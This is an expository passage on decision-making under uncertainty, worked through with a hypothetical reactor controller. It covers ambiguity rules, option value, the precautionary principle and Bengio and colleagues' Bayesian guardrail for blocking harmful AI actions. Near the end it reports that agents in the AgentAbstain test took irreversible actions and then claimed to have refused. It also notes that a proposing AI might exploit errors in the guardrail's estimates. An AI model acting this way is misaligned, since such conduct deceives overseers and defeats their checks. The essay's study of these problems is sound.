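The decision changes from waiting to quenching at an α of about 0.0084. If two models are equally likely, with an expected cost of zero under one and 100 million under the other, an averager would pay up to 50 million to avoid the situation, and an owner with an α of 0.0084 would pay up to about 60 million. An owner can more easily say how much they would pay in such a case than choose α directly.

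### A reversible third option

Suppose the controller can also reduce the reactor's power. This costs 20 million in lost production, halves the chance of an explosion and cannot cause a release. The expected cost of this option is 25 million under the mild model, 95 million under the moderate one and 270 million under the severe one.

| | Average cost | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
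| Wait | 101 | 500 | 400 |
| Quench | 220 | 300 | 290 |
| Reduce power | 70.5 | 270 | 170 |

Reducing power is the best choice under all three rules, and under smooth ambiguity aversion for every α. It has the lowest loss only if the moderate model is right, but its loss is never extremely high. It also gives time to learn more before doing anything irreversible, a benefit the figures don't include.

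A small change in one cost can end this agreement. If reducing power costs 60 million instead of 20 million, its average cost rises to 110.5 million, its worst case to 310 million and its greatest regret to 210 million. Averaging then favours waiting, the worst-case rule favours the quench, and only minimax regret still favours reducing power. The 40 million increase is less than 1% of the loss from an explosion.

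Minimax regret also has the weakness that adding an option the controller rejects can reverse its preference between two others. Suppose reducing power costs 100 million. When the controller can only quench or reduce power, the greatest regrets are 195 million for the quench and 250 million for reducing power, so it quenches. If it can also wait, the regret for the quench rises to 290 million, because waiting would have cost so little under the mild model, and the controller reduces power instead. Defenders can reply that regret should depend on the alternatives, because it compares an action with what was possible. But the rule is still awkward for engineers, who could change the controller's behaviour by programming in an option that it never uses.

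### Which models to admit

The worst-case rule needs a list of admitted models, and a single model can determine the decision. If the engineers drop the severe model, the worst case for waiting falls to 150 million, and a controller that can only wait or quench will wait. If they add a model with a 50% chance of an explosion and a 1% chance of a release, the worst case for reducing power becomes 1,270 million, and the controller quenches even though it could have reduced power for 20 million. It does so whether the engineers give the added model a chance of one in ten or one in a billion. If the controller averaged across the models instead, a weight of one in a billion would add only 2.50 currency units (not millions) to the expected cost of waiting.

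Adding an extreme model can also favor waiting. One with a 0.2% chance of an explosion and a 12% chance of a release raises the worst case for the quench to 650 million, which makes waiting the better of the original two options. Assuming the worst therefore doesn't always favor intervening, and someone who wanted a particular decision could usually find a model to justify it.

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, shows why admitting every model that the evidence does not rule out gives too large a set. Suppose someone has drawn a ball from an urn a million times, replacing it each time, and half the draws were black. Strictly, the draws rule out only urns with no black balls or only black balls. Everyone would want to exclude many more mixtures, but deciding how many requires judging both the evidence and how cautious to be.

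Klibanoff and colleagues make a related criticism. When one person uses a wider set of probabilities than another, an observer cannot tell whether that person knows less or is more cautious. In their own rule, the weights express beliefs and φ expresses caution, so two people can share the same beliefs but differ in caution, or the reverse. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does not settle which models to admit either, because it derives the set from a person's existing preferences. Engineers designing a controller have no such preferences and must choose the set themselves. Researchers who want to build a worst-case rule into AI systems face the same problem.

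Even so, the rule has a practical advantage over averaging. Engineers can often agree that a model deserves consideration without agreeing on its weight, and a regulator can examine a short list of the included models, with reasons.

### Refusing free information

Looking at free information never leaves someone who averages over the range worse off on average, because they can always ignore it, but it can leave someone who uses the worst-case rule worse off.

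If the owners of the original reactor, whose quench causes no release, know that the chance of an explosion is exactly 0.8%, the controller should hold back, because holding back costs 40 million on average and quenching costs 50 million. The control room has a lamp that is lit in half of all emergencies, but nobody knows what it indicates. In one model, explosions happen only when the lamp is lit, so the chance is 1.6% when it is lit and zero when it is not. In the other model, these chances are reversed.

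Whether the controller finds the lamp lit or unlit, the worst case is 1.6%, or an expected cost of 80 million, so it quenches. It can predict this before checking. Checking therefore guarantees a cost of 50 million, while not checking has an expected cost of 40 million under either model. By its own rule, the controller should refuse to check and should even pay up to 10 million to have the lamp covered.

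One reply is to choose a complete plan beforehand and stick to it. The plan "hold back whatever the lamp shows" costs 40 million under both models, so it is acceptable under the worst-case rule. A person might abandon the plan when the lamp lights up, but engineers can program a controller to follow it. They would have to accept that the controller will hold back even when the lamp is lit and the risk may be 1.6%.

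Economists have also found sets of probabilities for which the worst-case rule gives consistent answers before and after the information arrives, provided it arrives in a fixed order. For the lamp, such a set has to include a model in which the chance is 1.6% whether the lamp is lit or not. The controller would then quench from the start. Its decisions would be consistent, but only because its owners had discarded the overall chance of 0.8%, which was the one thing they knew for certain.

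Hill replies that every rule has some drawback, and that awkward results over a sequence of decisions may be worth accepting to handle severe uncertainty properly. That seems reasonable for a policy question that a government considers once. It is less convincing for a controller that receives new readings every second, because the controller would face the problem constantly.

### What averaging hides

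Hill illustrates the main complaint against averaging with two patients. A doctor thinks each has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for an invasive treatment. All the tests support that figure for the first patient, but the second patient's tests contradict each other, and two-thirds is only the doctor's best guess. Averaging requires the doctor to recommend the same treatment to both, but Hill thinks it may be reasonable to be more cautious with the second.

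The reactor's average costs would still be 101 and 220 million if all three models gave a 2.02% chance of an explosion and a 3.4% chance of a release. An owner who sees only those two averages cannot tell whether the engineers agree or whether one of them puts the chance of an explosion fifty times as high as another does.

People who favour averaging have a good partial answer, which is that disagreement among the models should affect whether to investigate further. If the choice is between waiting and quenching, knowing which of the three models is right would save 55 million on average, but nothing in the twin reactor. Once there is no more time to investigate, however, they see no reason to treat two cases with the same average differently.

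They also argue that people without a single probability for each event can be led to accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Hill replies that this holds only if people must buy and sell a bet at the same price. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and 20 white ones, and a bet pays $1 million if the next ball is black. Someone can reasonably refuse to pay more than $100,000 for the bet or to sell it for less than $800,000. No combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

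The opposite objection to smooth ambiguity aversion is that, since it gives each model a precise weight, people could use those weights to average the models' probabilities and act on the result. Most people would agree that a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize is a 10% chance, but the smooth rule treats the two differently if the 20% expresses doubt about a model. The economist Massimo Marinacci replies that chance and doubt about the right model are separate sources of uncertainty, and that people may legitimately dislike one more than the other. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) develop a version that keeps the two sources clearly separate, for people who believe that enough data would reveal the true model.

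The distinction has practical consequences for a company with many reactors. If a hundred identical controllers each wait through one such emergency, chance largely averages out, but an error in the model does not, because they all share it. If the severe model is right, the company should expect about ten explosions. An owner who could survive one explosion but not ten has a reason to give the severe model extra weight. Ordinary averaging can reflect this too, but only if the owner applies it to the company's total losses and counts ten explosions as more than ten times as bad as one.

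### More confidence for higher stakes

The worst-case rule is equally cautious whether a decision involves one dollar or a billion. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) proposes instead that the higher the stakes, the more confident we should be in a belief before relying on it. The philosopher Richard Bradley has developed the approach further, partly with Hill, and applied it to climate policy.

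In place of one set of models, Hill uses several, each containing the one before. A claim that holds throughout a small set deserves a little confidence, and a claim that holds throughout a large one deserves a lot. Hill compares the sets to a scientific community. A few leading scientists may agree on a claim that the wider profession disputes, while a claim that every member accepts is much safer to rely on. The decision maker chooses the set according to the stakes and then applies a rule such as the worst case to it:

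max over m in D(a) of c(a, m),

where D(a) is the set that suits the stakes of action a. Suppose the engineers have most confidence in the mild model and least in the severe one.

| Admitted models | Worst case for waiting | For quenching | For reducing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 300 | 25 |
| Mild and moderate | 150 | 300 | 95 |
| All three | 500 | 300 | 270 |

At a small pilot plant where every cost is a hundredth as large, the owners might decide that the mild and moderate models are enough. If they can only wait or quench, they wait. The full-size plant's owners have to consider all three models, so they quench. Averaging, minimax regret and the ordinary worst-case rule would each recommend the same action at both plants, because dividing every cost by a hundred doesn't change how the options rank. Under smooth ambiguity aversion, the choice can depend on the size of the costs.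 With an α of 0.01, the rule favours waiting at the pilot plant and quenching at the full-size one.

The proposal also divides the work sensibly between experts, who rank the models by confidence, and the people responsible for the decision, who choose how much confidence it requires. In Hill's example, Ann and Bob have identical beliefs about an urn and face a bet worth $1 billion. Ann considers every possible mixture of balls, while Bob considers only those with between 25% and 75% black. Ann is more cautious, but neither needs to misstate what they know. The reactor's engineers could likewise report their models without exaggerating the danger in one to make the owners take it seriously.

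Hill also allows a stricter rule, which prefers one action to another only if it is better under every model in the chosen set. With all three models, this rule cannot rank any two of the reactor's options. With only the mild and moderate models, it rules out the quench, because reducing power is cheaper under both, but it still cannot rank reducing power against waiting. *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (Hill, 2018) proposes leaving such decisions to another person, to one's future self or to nature. A controller with a minute to spare can call an operator, but with only a second left, deferring means waiting, which could cost 500 million.

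New evidence can change both the number of models and their ranking. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, suggests keeping the conditional beliefs one holds most confidently and giving up those held with less confidence. A controller would then need to store each belief along with how well supported it is.

Demanding more confidence when the stakes are higher makes the worst-case rule much more practical for small decisions, but helps less with irreversible ones. Higher stakes require considering more models, and for a loss of 5,000 million the set may include nearly every model the engineers can imagine. The decision then depends on the most extreme model again. Hill's approach shows who chose to include that model, but cannot determine whether they should have.

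### Losses without a known limit

So far an explosion has cost 5,000 million at most. Suppose that an explosion ten times as costly is also possible, with a tenth of the probability, and one a hundred times as costly with a hundredth of the probability, and so on. Each step adds another 101 million to the average cost of waiting. After two steps the total is 303 million, more than the 220 million for quenching, and if the steps never end, it is infinite. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the total would never exceed about 112 million. The average cost therefore depends on how fast the probability falls compared with how fast the loss grows, and nobody has data on explosions costing more than 5,000 million.

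Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that this is a general problem for catastrophes whose scale is uncertain. Suppose that future shocks to the economy follow a normal distribution. If economists knew its standard deviation, a shock six standard deviations below the mean would have a one in a billion chance. But they have to estimate the standard deviation from data, and the true value may be larger than their estimate. Once they account for that uncertainty, they have to use a Student's t distribution, which has much fatter tails. With ten observations and a known mean, the chance of a shock six estimated standard deviations below the mean is about one in 15,000. With more observations, the two distributions differ greatly only farther out in the tail, but the difference doesn't disappear.

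The harm from such shocks grows even faster than their size. In Weitzman's model, shocks act on the logarithm of consumption, and an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. At the level of risk aversion he considers plausible, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Each halving is an equal step down in the logarithm, so the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with the size of the shock, while the probability of the shock falls only as a power of its size. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the amount society should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption has no finite limit. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

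To get a finite answer, Weitzman has to assume a lowest possible level of consumption, which he derives from the value people place on reducing their risk of death. With ordinary estimates of that value, an analyst must consider disasters that destroy up to 99% of consumption. If civilization is worth ten times as much per person, the figure is 99.9%. The result depends heavily on this minimum, which no data can settle. Weitzman adds that a separate theory of ambiguity aversion may be unnecessary, at least for catastrophes without a clear limit, because ordinary averaging already produces extreme caution once it includes doubt about the size of the tail.

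William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs special conditions, which fail in a wide range of cases. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objects that Weitzman's measure of welfare becomes infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinous.

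Nordhaus also doubts that real tails are fat enough. If the probability of a very low level of consumption c falls in proportion to cᵏ, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if risk aversion is at least 1 + k. He estimates from economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 that k is about 4, or 2.4 for the very largest declines. Even if k were 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, twice the value Weitzman uses. But his estimate is another extrapolation from milder events. Wars and turmoil in commodity prices account for many of the largest declines, which may therefore be a poor guide to warming that no country has experienced.

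Perhaps Nordhaus's best point is that the theorem does not include a decision. A catastrophe matters to a choice only if the choice affects it. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, their probability would be irrelevant to policy, however bad they were. In the reactor example, suppose that toxic releases have the same tail as explosions. Each further step adds 101 million to the cost of waiting and 170 million to the cost of quenching. Both totals grow without limit, but waiting is cheaper however many steps the owners count. The tail changes the decision only if it is fatter for one action than for the other.

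Weitzman had already answered the earlier critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepts that nobody would pay an infinite amount and points out that Nordhaus uses the same kind of welfare function in his own models. Analysts can easily remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or changing the function, but the result is still a very large number that depends on how they did it. He would keep cost-benefit analysis, but wants economists to publish results for many assumptions about the extremes and to admit when those results disagree.

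The two economists disagree less about mathematics than about how often the theorem's conditions hold. Weitzman excludes cases where only a small part of society's wealth is exposed, and a single reactor is such a case. Its owners can count the people and buildings within reach of an explosion or a gas cloud and set an upper limit on the loss from each event. They should do this before comparing decision rules because, on the assumptions above, raising the limit for explosions from 5,000 to 500,000 million would by itself reverse the decision to wait.

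## When is it better to wait than to take an irreversible action?

The rules in the previous section compare actions as if the controller had to choose at once and would get no more information. If a better measurement is due in thirty seconds, they leave out a benefit of pausing, which is that the controller can use the measurement before deciding whether to quench, a step it cannot undo. Economists call this benefit "option value".

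### The two-period argument

The argument for waiting before an irreversible action comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. A government that preserves the forest this year can still allow logging next year, but it cannot bring back a forest that loggers have cut down. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

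Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. B₁(0) is the first-period benefit of preserving the forest and B₁(1) that of logging it. The second-period benefits, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ), depend on something unknown, θ, which everyone learns when the second period starts. Logging now settles both periods, so it is worth

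B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Preserving now leaves the second choice until θ is known, so it is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

An analyst who forgets about the learning would replace the last term with max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. The option value is the difference,

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

It is never negative, because someone who learns θ can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

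Suppose that logging at once earns 10 in the first period and preserving earns nothing. In the second period, logged land is worth 60, and the forest is worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability. Logging at once is then worth 70. The forgetful analyst values preservation at only 60, the return from logging later, because the forest is worth just 50 on average. But a government that waits will keep the forest if it is worth 100 and log it otherwise, which averages 80. The option value is 20, twice the 10 that the government gives up by postponing the logging. (Learning improves the best achievable result by only 10, from 70 to 80. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes these two quantities.)

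An irreversible action needs a stronger justification than expected losses alone would require. Ben Bernanke (1980) applied the same reasoning to business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluding that a firm should commit only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain.

*Metis AI* (2026) argues that AI systems built to maximise expected utility will commit too early because they treat a decision as a single calculation. This is true only of systems that leave their own later choices out of the calculation. Fisher's formula is itself an expected value, and a system that maximises it will wait whenever waiting is worthwhile.

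Some planning software never stops to gather information before acting, because it must fix its whole route in advance. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doors, one of them locked at random. Guessing takes 10 steps if the guess is right and 18 if it is wrong, or 14 on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds a 2-step detour, for a total of 12. A planner with a fixed route never checks, because the detour only makes the route longer. The researchers built a planner whose later steps can depend on what it observes, and it had the highest average success rate on nine tasks with irreversible failures.

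### What information is worth to the controller

In the original reactor, quenching releases no gas, and the 2% forecast is again a weighted average of two models, one giving 0.8% with a weight of three quarters and the other 5.6% with a weight of one quarter. Quenching at once costs 50 million. If the controller could first learn which model is right, it would hold back if it were the first, at an expected cost of 40 million, and quench if it were the second. The average cost would then be 42.5 million, so the information is worth 7.5 million.

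A delay that adds d to the chance of an explosion has an expected cost of d × 5,000 million, so this delay is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.15 percentage points. If the controller can get the answer within that limit, it should pause even though the forecast is twice the action threshold.

Information is worth more in the version with a possible toxic release and three models. The best immediate choice there is to reduce power, at an average cost of 70.5 million. A controller that knew the right model would hold back under the mild one, reduce power under the moderate one and quench under the severe one, for an average of

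0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 95 + 0.1 × 100 = 44.5 million.

The information is worth 26 million, so waiting for it is worthwhile only if the delay raises the chance of an explosion by less than about 0.52 percentage points.

Real tests make mistakes, and a test's value falls quickly as its error rate rises. Suppose a test indicates whether the heat comes from an impurity (the mild model) or a runaway reaction (the other two models), and is equally accurate in both cases.

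| Accuracy | If it indicates an impurity | If it indicates a runaway | Value of the test | Largest added risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Reduce power | Reduce power | 0 | None |
| 90% | Hold back | Reduce power | 4.2 million | 0.08 points |
| 95% | Hold back | Quench | 13.1 million | 0.26 points |
| 100% | Hold back | Quench | 24.5 million | 0.49 points |

The 80% test is worthless because the controller would reduce power whatever the result. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) argues more generally that a diagnosis has value only if the agent assigns some probability to both sides of its threshold. For the original reactor, narrowing a range of 0.5% to 3% could change the decision because the range spans the 1% threshold. Narrowing a range of 2% to 8% would not change the decision, even though that range is wider, because all of it is above 1%.

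### Explosions are irreversible too

The quench and an explosion are both irreversible, so option value does not necessarily favour inaction. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes the same difficulty in climate policy. Countries that wait let greenhouse gases build up for centuries, while countries that act early spend money they cannot recover on equipment. Judge Richard Posner used option value to argue for early cuts in emissions, and other writers have used it to argue for delay. Sunstein thinks waiting to learn makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime, and that too much would be lost by waiting on climate change.

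Whether the controller should wait depends partly on how fast the evidence arrives. If the reactor may explode within twenty seconds and the analysis takes a minute, the analysis is no use. Waiting for it would amount to deciding not to act, so the controller should choose at once by the rules of the previous section.

Whether to wait also depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose the first ten seconds of delay add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of an explosion. If each later ten seconds adds the same amount, the controller can spend more than eight minutes on a perfect diagnosis before the added risk reaches 0.52 points. If the amount doubles every ten seconds, the controller has just under a minute.

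The remaining condition is that the useful actions are still available after the delay. The table assumes a perfect diagnosis and no added risk.

| Still possible after the delay | Average cost | Compared with reducing power at once |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 44.5 million | Saves 26 million |
| Holding back or quenching | 46 million | Saves 24.5 million |
| Holding back or reducing power | 61.5 million | Saves 9 million |
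| Only holding back | 101 million | Loses 30.5 million |

Losing one of the two protective actions is tolerable because the other can partly replace it, but losing both makes the diagnosis useless. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related rule for decisions in which information improves while some options expire. If the expected gain from better information is at least as large as the loss from delay, an agent can leave the lasting options for later and consider only the expiring ones now. If reducing power works only in the first thirty seconds but the quench works for two minutes, the controller should first decide whether to reduce power.

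Always waiting is no safer than always acting. Liu and colleagues tested waiting in a simulated business that orders stock from a cheap supplier with an early deadline and a more expensive one that stays open. When they added a surcharge for late orders, a policy of always deferring to the more expensive supplier did worse and worse, and eventually fell behind a policy that could order early.

More observation also has diminishing returns. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) finds that delay is often best when two options are hard to tell apart and little is lost by observing longer. For some problems of this type, one can calculate in advance an upper limit on how many observations could be useful.

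### The precautionary principle

Environmental law addresses uncertain threats with the precautionary principle. Its weak form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. Few people would disagree with the weak form, but it does not tell a controller what to do.

The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, sets out a stronger form of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

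Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form gives no direction, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because each of these creates some risk. In the reactor case, the quench may release toxic gas, and both holding back and reducing power may end in an explosion, so the strong form rules out all three. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest. For example, an engineer who thinks only of explosions will believe that the principle requires the quench.

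*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle as a rule about who must show that something is safe, which gives companies a reason to research their risks. It is sensible to require the reactor's owners to show that the controller is safe before they install it, but this rule cannot help the controller choose once an emergency has begun.

Other philosophers have narrowed the principle. Stephen Gardiner's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises it, applies the worst-case rule only under four conditions:

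- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the decision makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable results;
- the threats are realistic.

The original reactor may meet these conditions if its owners can easily bear a loss of 50 million, and the rule then favours the quench. If a toxic release is possible, no option guarantees an acceptable result, so the rule does not apply.

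Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions pick out easy cases, in which rules that normally conflict agree. The original reactor case supports his objection. If the chance of an explosion is between 0.5% and 3%, the greatest regret is 25 million for quenching and 100 million for holding back, so minimax regret also favours quenching.

Steel's version of the precautionary principle has an adjustable trigger. Its user specifies how serious a harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take in response. The precaution must then pass two tests. Consistency requires that the same trigger does not also count against the precaution. Efficiency requires choosing the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test. Steel does not require the evidence to be a probability, but the tests can be illustrated with numbers.

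| | Chance of an explosion or release, averaged over the models | Highest chance under any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 2.02% | 10% |
| Quench | 3.4% | 5% |
| Reduce power | 1.01% | 5% |

Suppose the trigger is an average chance of harm of 1.5% across the engineers' models. Holding back and the quench both meet this trigger, so the quench fails the consistency test and only reducing power passes. If the engineers do not trust the weights they give the models, they can use the highest chance under any model instead and set the trigger at, say, 7%. The quench and reducing power then both pass, and efficiency favours reducing power because it costs 20 million instead of 50 million.

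This answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis, at least where a mild option exists. If the controller can only hold back or quench, the averages and the highest chances lead to different decisions. No trigger based on the averages can consistently justify the quench, but a trigger of 7% based on the highest chances does. Steel's tests remove contradictions, but the engineers still have to choose whether to average the models or use the highest chance.

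### Buying time in stages

The economist Alan Randall, who defends precaution, wants remedies that both protect against a threat and produce evidence about it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would accept weaker evidence of danger for a remedy that is likely to produce new information. A controller can follow this advice by slowing the reaction, raising an alarm or calling a person before it does anything irreversible.

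Suppose that reducing power during the diagnosis costs 2 million and halves the risk added by the delay. A perfect diagnosis is then worth waiting for even if the same delay at full power would add as much as 0.96 percentage points of risk. Without the reduction, the limit is 0.52 points. If the reaction has already become self-sustaining, reducing power achieves nothing and the controller has lost the time. Slowing the reaction can also hide evidence about which of the three models is right, if they differ most at high temperatures.

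An alarm works by reducing the loss. If an evacuation would cut the cost of an explosion from 5,000 million to 2,000 million, the original reactor's action threshold rises from 1% to 2.5%, and a forecast of 2% no longer justifies the quench. The higher threshold applies only once people have left. If the alarm sounds too late for them to get away, the threshold is still 1%. At a forecast of 2%, a controller set for an empty site will then wrongly withhold the quench, and the expected cost of waiting will be twice that of quenching.

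Calling a person takes time that the controller may not have. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models office tasks in which several AI agents share one human who is only sometimes available. Each question carries separate penalties for the interruption, the answer and the delay. An agent can keep working while its question is pending and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. The paper shows that an agent with other useful work to do may be better off asking earlier, because it then loses less by waiting. Similarly, the controller should call the operator at the first sign of trouble and continue its own diagnosis.

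Suppose an operator has a one in four chance of becoming free in each ten-second interval. The average wait is forty seconds, but there is an 18% chance that the operator has not responded after a minute. Assume that the operator identifies the right model immediately on responding, and ignore the danger that builds up during the minute.

| If nobody responds within a minute | Average cost |
|---|---|
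| The controller holds back | 54.6 million |
| The controller reduces power | 49.1 million |

Both are better than reducing power at once for 70.5 million. But if the controller does nothing when it gets no answer, calling the operator is worthwhile only if the operator responds in time at least 54% of the time. Wang and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct, whereas a real operator needs time to understand the situation and may misjudge it. They mention earlier work by Scerri and colleagues (2002) on handovers that a system can revise if the person is slow to respond. The second row of the table requires this kind of handover.

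*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends asking the question that would most reduce the uncertainty relevant to the decision, even if the agent is less sure about something else. The controller may have no idea which ingredient is contaminated, but if the response is the same whichever ingredient it is, the controller should ask about the cooling pump instead.

A pause has to come before the irreversible step. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise when not to act, describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and only then claimed to have refused the task. A controller can also wait too long and hand over to the operator when the protective actions no longer work. It therefore needs a deadline based on the slowest action it may still have to take. If the quench needs 15 seconds to spread through the vessel and must finish within 90 seconds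 of the first warning, the controller has to decide within 75 seconds of that warning, whether or not anyone has answered.

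## Can an AI be made to act on its most cautious plausible model?

The worst-case rule needs a list of models, and one far-fetched model on the list can determine the decision. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the data to draw up the list. They aim to build a guardrail that checks each action of an AI system before it runs and blocks the action if its estimated probability of harm is too high.

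### A committee of experts

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of how the world works, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member states the probability that it will cause harm.

Averaging these figures is like taking a vote, and it fails if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Suppose nine members put the chance of an explosion at 0.2% and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 10%. The average is 1.18%, about an eighth of the true figure. The highest figure cannot be too low, because one of the members has the correct figure.

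Real theories differ in how well they fit the data. Bayesian inference gives each theory a prior weight and revises it as data arrive, so the committee should include only theories whose weight remains high enough.

To decide which ones, list the theories from the highest current weight to the lowest. The nth theory stays if

w(n) ≥ α × [w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n)].

The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls caution. (It is unrelated to the α of smooth ambiguity aversion.) At α = 1 only the most likely model normally remains, and lower values admit less likely ones. The three models of the reactor whose quench may release toxic gas have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the highest chance of an explosion or a release under any admitted model.

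| α | Admitted models | Wait | Quench | Reduce power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.33 | Mild | 0.2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.33 | Mild and moderate | 3% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Below 0.1 | All three | 10% | 5% | 5% |

If the guardrail blocks anything above 1%, it allows waiting and reducing power at α = 0.5 but blocks all three options at α = 0.2. A controller that does nothing is still waiting, which is one of the blocked options, so the owners also have to choose a fallback for such cases.

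### The bound and its assumptions

Let P be the prior weight of the true theory, and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × P,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is never higher than the highest chance under any admitted theory. This holds for every action and at all times.

The proof limits how far the true theory's weight can fall. Since the true theory generates the data, the data can count heavily against it only by chance. The probability that its weight ever drops below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. (By the same inequality, the imaginary gambler in Chen and Weng's method has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one unit into 20.) If the weight never drops that far, it stays above α, and the theory is always admitted because the weights sum to one.

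The most important assumption is that the true theory is on the original list, with a weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with an example like this. A coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. As the tosses continue, the weight shifts back and forth between these two wrong theories forever, with each in turn coming close to certainty. If the reactor's engineers have not thought of a contaminant that reacts with the quench, the bound may be far too low, however small they make α.

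The engineers must also set α without knowing which theory is true, so they have to guess the true theory's starting weight. If the severe model is true and started at 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.005. With a million equally weighted theories, the same guarantee requires an α below 5 in 100 million.

The proof also assumes exact weights, which nobody can compute for a realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks but warn that the AI proposing actions might learn to exploit errors in those estimates. Someone must also define harm and supply data about it.

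The bound does not require observations to be independent or to come from unchanging conditions, which suits emergencies. A simpler version does assume independent observations. It uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm, and it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

### The exploding machine

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten options. Each option has a random selection of ten features, and a hidden set of features determines the rewards. An option's average reward is the number of its features that are in the hidden set, and actual rewards vary around that average.

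If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best option in a typical episode, so seeking high rewards is dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every option. The 1,024 theories about which features yield reward all have equal prior weight.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several limits on the estimated chance of an explosion.

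| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability (a "cheating" guardrail) | Almost no deaths at strict limits |
| Average over all theories | No deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths at looser ones |
| Highest figure in the plausible set | Depends strongly on α |
| Figure from the single cautious theory | Few deaths and little reward |

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at a limit of 10%, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives an overall 93% chance of an explosion.

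With α close to 1, the guardrail based on the plausible set rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. The extra risk raised rewards, but at the 10% limit early deaths began to reduce them. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. Loosening the limit hardly helped, because the estimates were usually too high. Intermediate settings performed slightly better than simple averaging in some cases and slightly worse in others.

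The guarantee applies only when α is set very cautiously. Each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. At that setting, all 1,024 theories are considered at the start, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward, so most options look likely to explode.

At higher values of α, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this good overall record came from the less dangerous options. For options with a true 50% chance of exploding, a high α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

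### A pessimist with a mentor

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. Even a huge data set may fit some simple theory under which harmless actions look harmful. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

Cohen and Hutter's agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. The agent hands the decision to the mentor if it estimates that the mentor would do much better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

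They prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of its asking for help falls towards zero. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. For a broad class of such events, the probability that the agent never causes one for the first time is at least

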